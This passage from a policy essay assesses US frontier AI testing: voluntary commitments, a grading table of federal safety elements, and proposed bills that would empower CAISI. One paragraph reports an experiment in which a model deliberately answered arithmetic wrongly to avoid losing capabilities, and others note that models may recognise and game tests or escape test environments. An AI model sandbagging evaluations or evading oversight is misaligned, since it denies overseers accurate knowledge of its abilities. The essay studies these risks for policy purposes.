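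Holden Karnofsky described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Each commitment pairs an ability with a precaution. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not get that help and that thieves could not take the weights. If the developer could not do this in time, it would delay the model. Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about when such models will arrive could still agree on what to do if one does. The approach also places little burden on companies until a test shows that a model has such an ability.

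At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, whose GLM models CAISI tested in 2026. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their policies and explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. Companies face no penalty under the commitments for breaking them.

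Anthropic followed this logic when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests had not established that the model passed the company's threshold for help with weapons, but they could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. These included the filters that CAISI and UK AISI had attacked. Anthropic acted on an ambiguous result because it had already decided what to do, but it had also chosen the threshold and judged the result itself.

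California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow such policies, though in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

### Grading the nine elements

The table divides the program into nine elements, each with one grade for the plan's text and another for practice by December 2026. "Weaker" means the element was kept in a weaker form. "Dropped" means it is missing, even if the federal government had never adopted it.

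| Element | Plan text, July 2025 | Practice, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert government testing before release | Weaker | Kept |
| Coverage of cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and loss of control | Weaker | Weaker |
| Measurement science | Kept | Kept |
| Duty to report | Dropped | Dropped |
| Capability thresholds with consequences | Dropped | Weaker |
| Independent checking and publication | Weaker | Weaker |
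| Incident reporting | Weaker | Weaker |
| Security of model weights | Kept | Weaker |
| Cooperation among national institutes | Dropped | Kept |

The plan recommends testing by government experts but does not say that it should happen before release. By May 2026, CAISI had gone further by announcing agreements with five developers that provide for tests both before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, but so were the Seoul commitments, which let companies decide how far governments should take part. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but is not one of the five developers.

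The main gap in coverage is loss of control, which appears neither in the plan's testing section nor among the risks on NIST's current page about CAISI. There is a smaller gap in biology. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* pointed out that most frontier systems are language models, which pose different risks from models built for biology. A specialized protein-design model might be dangerous without counting as a frontier model, and Biden's order had a separate, lower computing threshold for such cases. In practice, hacking has received the most attention. In October 2026, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

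The plan fully supports measurement science, and agencies have followed up with guidelines, a NIST testing platform and DARPA's AI Forge. This was probably the easiest part of the program to keep, because research on testing places no requirements on developers and supports the plan's goal of faster adoption.

The federal duty to report test results came from Biden's Executive Order 14110 and ended with it. Neither the plan nor Executive Order 14409 restored that duty.

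Thresholds are the hardest element to grade. The plan has none, but Executive Order 14409 created one for hacking. A model that crosses it qualifies for early government access and a staged release to trusted partners, if its developer agrees. A threshold therefore exists, but its consequence is mild, so "weaker" seems fairer than "dropped". The government has also imposed consequences without a threshold, so the companies affected could not have looked up in advance which test result would lead to them. It suspended foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and Transformer reports that it delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it.

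CAISI's testers are independent of the companies, so some outside checking survives in both columns. Much less publication survives. The plan recommends it only for findings about Chinese propaganda and censorship, and all the model assessments NIST lists from after the June 2026 halt concern Chinese models, so the public cannot check what CAISI found in American ones.

The plan treats incidents mainly as emergencies to prepare for. It recommends adding AI to agencies' response plans and encouraging people to share information about vulnerabilities, but it does not require developers to report incidents. Agencies have followed up with guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST and CAISI, begins with the plan's recommendations on incident response, and CAISI published practices for developers in October.

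In summer 2026, Hugging Face found and stopped an intruder by itself, and OpenAI took another five days to realize that one of its own tests was responsible for the break-in, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. A reporting duty on OpenAI alone would not have helped during those five days, because the company did not know it had anything to report. An office that also received reports from victims might have made the connection sooner.

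On the security of model weights, the plan's text is graded "kept" because it names agencies to help developers prevent theft and to write standards for data centers that can resist foreign states. Unlike the companies' policies, the plan does not call for tighter security as a model's abilities grow. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave much of this work to defense, energy and intelligence officials, and NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no data center standard. Practice gets a lower grade than the text, but this grade is less certain than the others because progress may be classified.

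Cooperation among national institutes continued with little support from the plan, which does not mention CAISI's foreign counterparts and criticizes international bodies for too many efforts that promote "burdensome regulations". CAISI kept testing models with UK AISI. The international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, also survived. It replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation, and science" and has published a list of key practices.

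Adding up the grades would be misleading because the elements are not equally important. The elements that the government can carry out alone or with a willing partner received the highest grades. Those that would bind a developer received the lowest, including the threshold, which gave test results their purpose in the original program.

### Did the plan save what is hardest to rebuild?

Many specialists welcomed the testing provisions when the plan came out. The Center for Health Security called their inclusion "critical". R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* that the government should stay at the forefront of evaluating these risks. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of IAPS found it "exciting" that the plan mentioned CAISI 17 times, since the center's survival had been uncertain until a month and a half earlier.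 When the center was renamed in June, MacKenzie had said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that its core mission would continue because of bipartisan support.

Their relief suggests a good argument for the plan. A government can write a reporting rule in months, but it takes years to assemble people who know how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, develop tests with weapons specialists and persuade companies to hand over versions of their models without safeguards. A future Congress that wants compulsory tests will need such people to run them.

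On this view, the plan also gave up very little compulsion, because federal rules had never gone beyond reporting.

Both parts of this argument have problems. The White House wrote in the plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". If so, the reporting duty was a first step, and repealing it also removed whatever would have come next. As for expertise and access, Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal effort at NIST in 2023, wrote in August 2026 that its "small, excellent team" had lacked the funding and access to work inside the companies. Taylor thought this gap had never closed. If he is right, the plan preserved an office that was already too weak for its job.

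The opposing argument is that a test without a threshold or a consequence provides information but sets no limit. Some favorable reactions to the plan in July 2025 already leaned toward this view. Cara Labrador of IAPS wrote that if Washington limits state policy, it should follow with a federal law that gives developers reasons to put security first and raises awareness of dangerous abilities.

Events in 2026 supported this argument. Transformer observed that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. The government had its own test results when it restricted the model, but they apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among Sacks, Wiles,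 Bessent and several business leaders.

Test results can still lead to limits on a model when someone has promised to act on them. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor could leave that to the companies, because they had pledged in Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous. This was reasonable while the pledges were firm. The plan mentions neither the pledges nor the companies' policies, and it offers nothing to replace them if companies back out. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy therefore made CAISI's tests less consequential, although CAISI had not changed.

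Charlie Bullock, one of the plan's most favorable reviewers, wrote in July 2025 that the government needed legal authority as well as staff and expertise, and a year later it still did. Bullock told Transformer it would be good if the United States could "do stuff that UK AISI does". He thought CAISI's proposed budget increase would let it do its current work only slightly better. He expects Congress to act in bursts, perhaps after a frightening incident. By August 2026, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

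The plan's defenders were right that CAISI was worth saving, and the best evidence is the agreements CAISI quickly reached in May 2026. But the critics describe the resulting system more accurately. Developers get help if they want it, though the test itself is unlikely to stop a developer that doesn't want to be stopped.

### What compulsion would and would not fix

When testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse, and it is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result or is in a hurry. The missing tests may therefore be the ones that matter most. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep testing voluntary or require it for some models before release. A requirement would prevent American companies from refusing, but it would be hard to enforce against developers in China.

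Compulsory testing would also create more work for CAISI, which has $10 million a year. If every developer had to wait for its approval, a shortage of testers would hold up the whole industry, and officials would face pressure to approve models after a superficial check. Without a larger budget, a testing law could give the public more confidence in the models than the tests justify.

Limited time is a separate problem, since Executive Order 14409 offers testers up to 30 days. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, testers who run 1,000 sessions have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If people then run a million sessions a day, the dangerous behavior will occur about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by looking for conditions that provoke it, but that takes time and a good understanding of how the developer built the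 model.

Taylor compares testing AI models to making computer chips. Measuring wafers after each step shows a factory which step went wrong while it can still fix it, whereas testing only finished wafers shows just that one has failed. Most frontier testing happens at the end of development, and Taylor wants government evaluators to work alongside developers' teams throughout. The Hugging Face break-in supports this because it happened during an evaluation, and a check shortly before release comes too late for such accidents. However, permanent access would be more intrusive than a 30-day review, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

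Models may also behave differently during a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the testing group Apollo Research describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove some of what it had learned. It then gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise solve. DARPA later warned that capable agents may recognize tests, which suggests that the problem persists.

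Making evaluations mandatory does nothing to stop a model from holding back on them, and could make the problem worse. When a high score can block a release, the developer has a reason to want a low one, and a model that understands the rule might have a reason to produce one. The remedy is better measurement, such as checking whether a model's inner workings show that it is holding back, so for this problem the research that the plan kept matters more than the duties it left out.

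### Bills that would add duties and consequences

A House bill proposed in June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). This is close to what Biden's order required, but as a law it would survive a change of president.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would do more. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, although officials could adjust the figure. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists its main requirements. Large developers would have to publish and follow a policy that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, protection of model weights and rules for deployment decisions. They would have to report safety incidents, and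 state attorneys general could request the reports. The largest developers would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.

This would turn much of the Seoul commitments into law. Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But its effects might be modest. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have made companies hire an auditor without making them follow the auditor's recommendations, Transformer reported.

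The broader draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Transformer's view, the clause on state laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Supporters of federal testing may therefore get a national testing requirement only by giving up state laws that already work.

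Other proposals would let the government stop a model:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025, is the most direct. It would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model without taking part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day.
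- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state laws, and the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.
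- A bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would come after the danger had appeared, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The Congressional Research Service also cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations before deployment. The bill mainly addresses discrimination, so it would do little about weapons or hacking.

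A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, released in October 2026 comes closest to the whole program. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones, that cover loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Government and private testers would examine models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said national security specialists would run biological and nuclear tests, while private groups might test whether agents deceive their operators.

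The framework states principles without legislative text and leaves enforcement unsettled, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Its ideas have better prospects than most because Democrats won the Senate and Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January 2027. The president would still have to sign any bill, and he has ruled out compulsory licensing in one executive order and asked companies to police themselves.

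### A statute for CAISI, and outside assessors

The House's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a legal basis and somewhat more money. In the Senate, Cantwell has cosponsored a similar bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would also direct the center to develop voluntary testing standards. Neither bill would require a company to act on a finding.

The House bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War, since Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy is the most natural candidate because it already has nuclear expertise and secure computers. But a move would take time, and CAISI might lose the companies' trust if a less familiar agency took over.

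Lawmakers could also give part of the work to outsiders. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, these would be licensed private auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, unless it fears losing its license more than losing the client. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists avoids this problem by using research centers that already work under contract to the Defense Department. Liu compares the arrangement to the government's approval process for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and federal agencies make the final decision.

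Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. The frontier companies would fund it, and it would test models that they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. The proposal also lacks two features of FINRA, which most brokers must join by law and which a federal agency supervises. A testing body with both features would be considerably stronger than one that depends on volunteers.

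Taylor proposes that CAISI publish some of its frontier evaluations alongside the classified tests, starting with biodefense, child safety and ways to trace synthetic material. Agencies could then refuse to buy a system that lacks evidence from these public tests, which would give the results consequences without a new regulatory law. CAISI already has the groundwork for this in an agreement with the government's central purchasing agency to support evaluations during procurement. But purchasing rules would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to other customers.

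Taylor considers the objection that publishing tests would help adversaries evade them, and replies that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because published test questions soon lose their value, while a public encryption algorithm remains secure as long as its key is secret. CAISI could keep its questions private and still publish its methods, its scores and the uncertainty in those scores.
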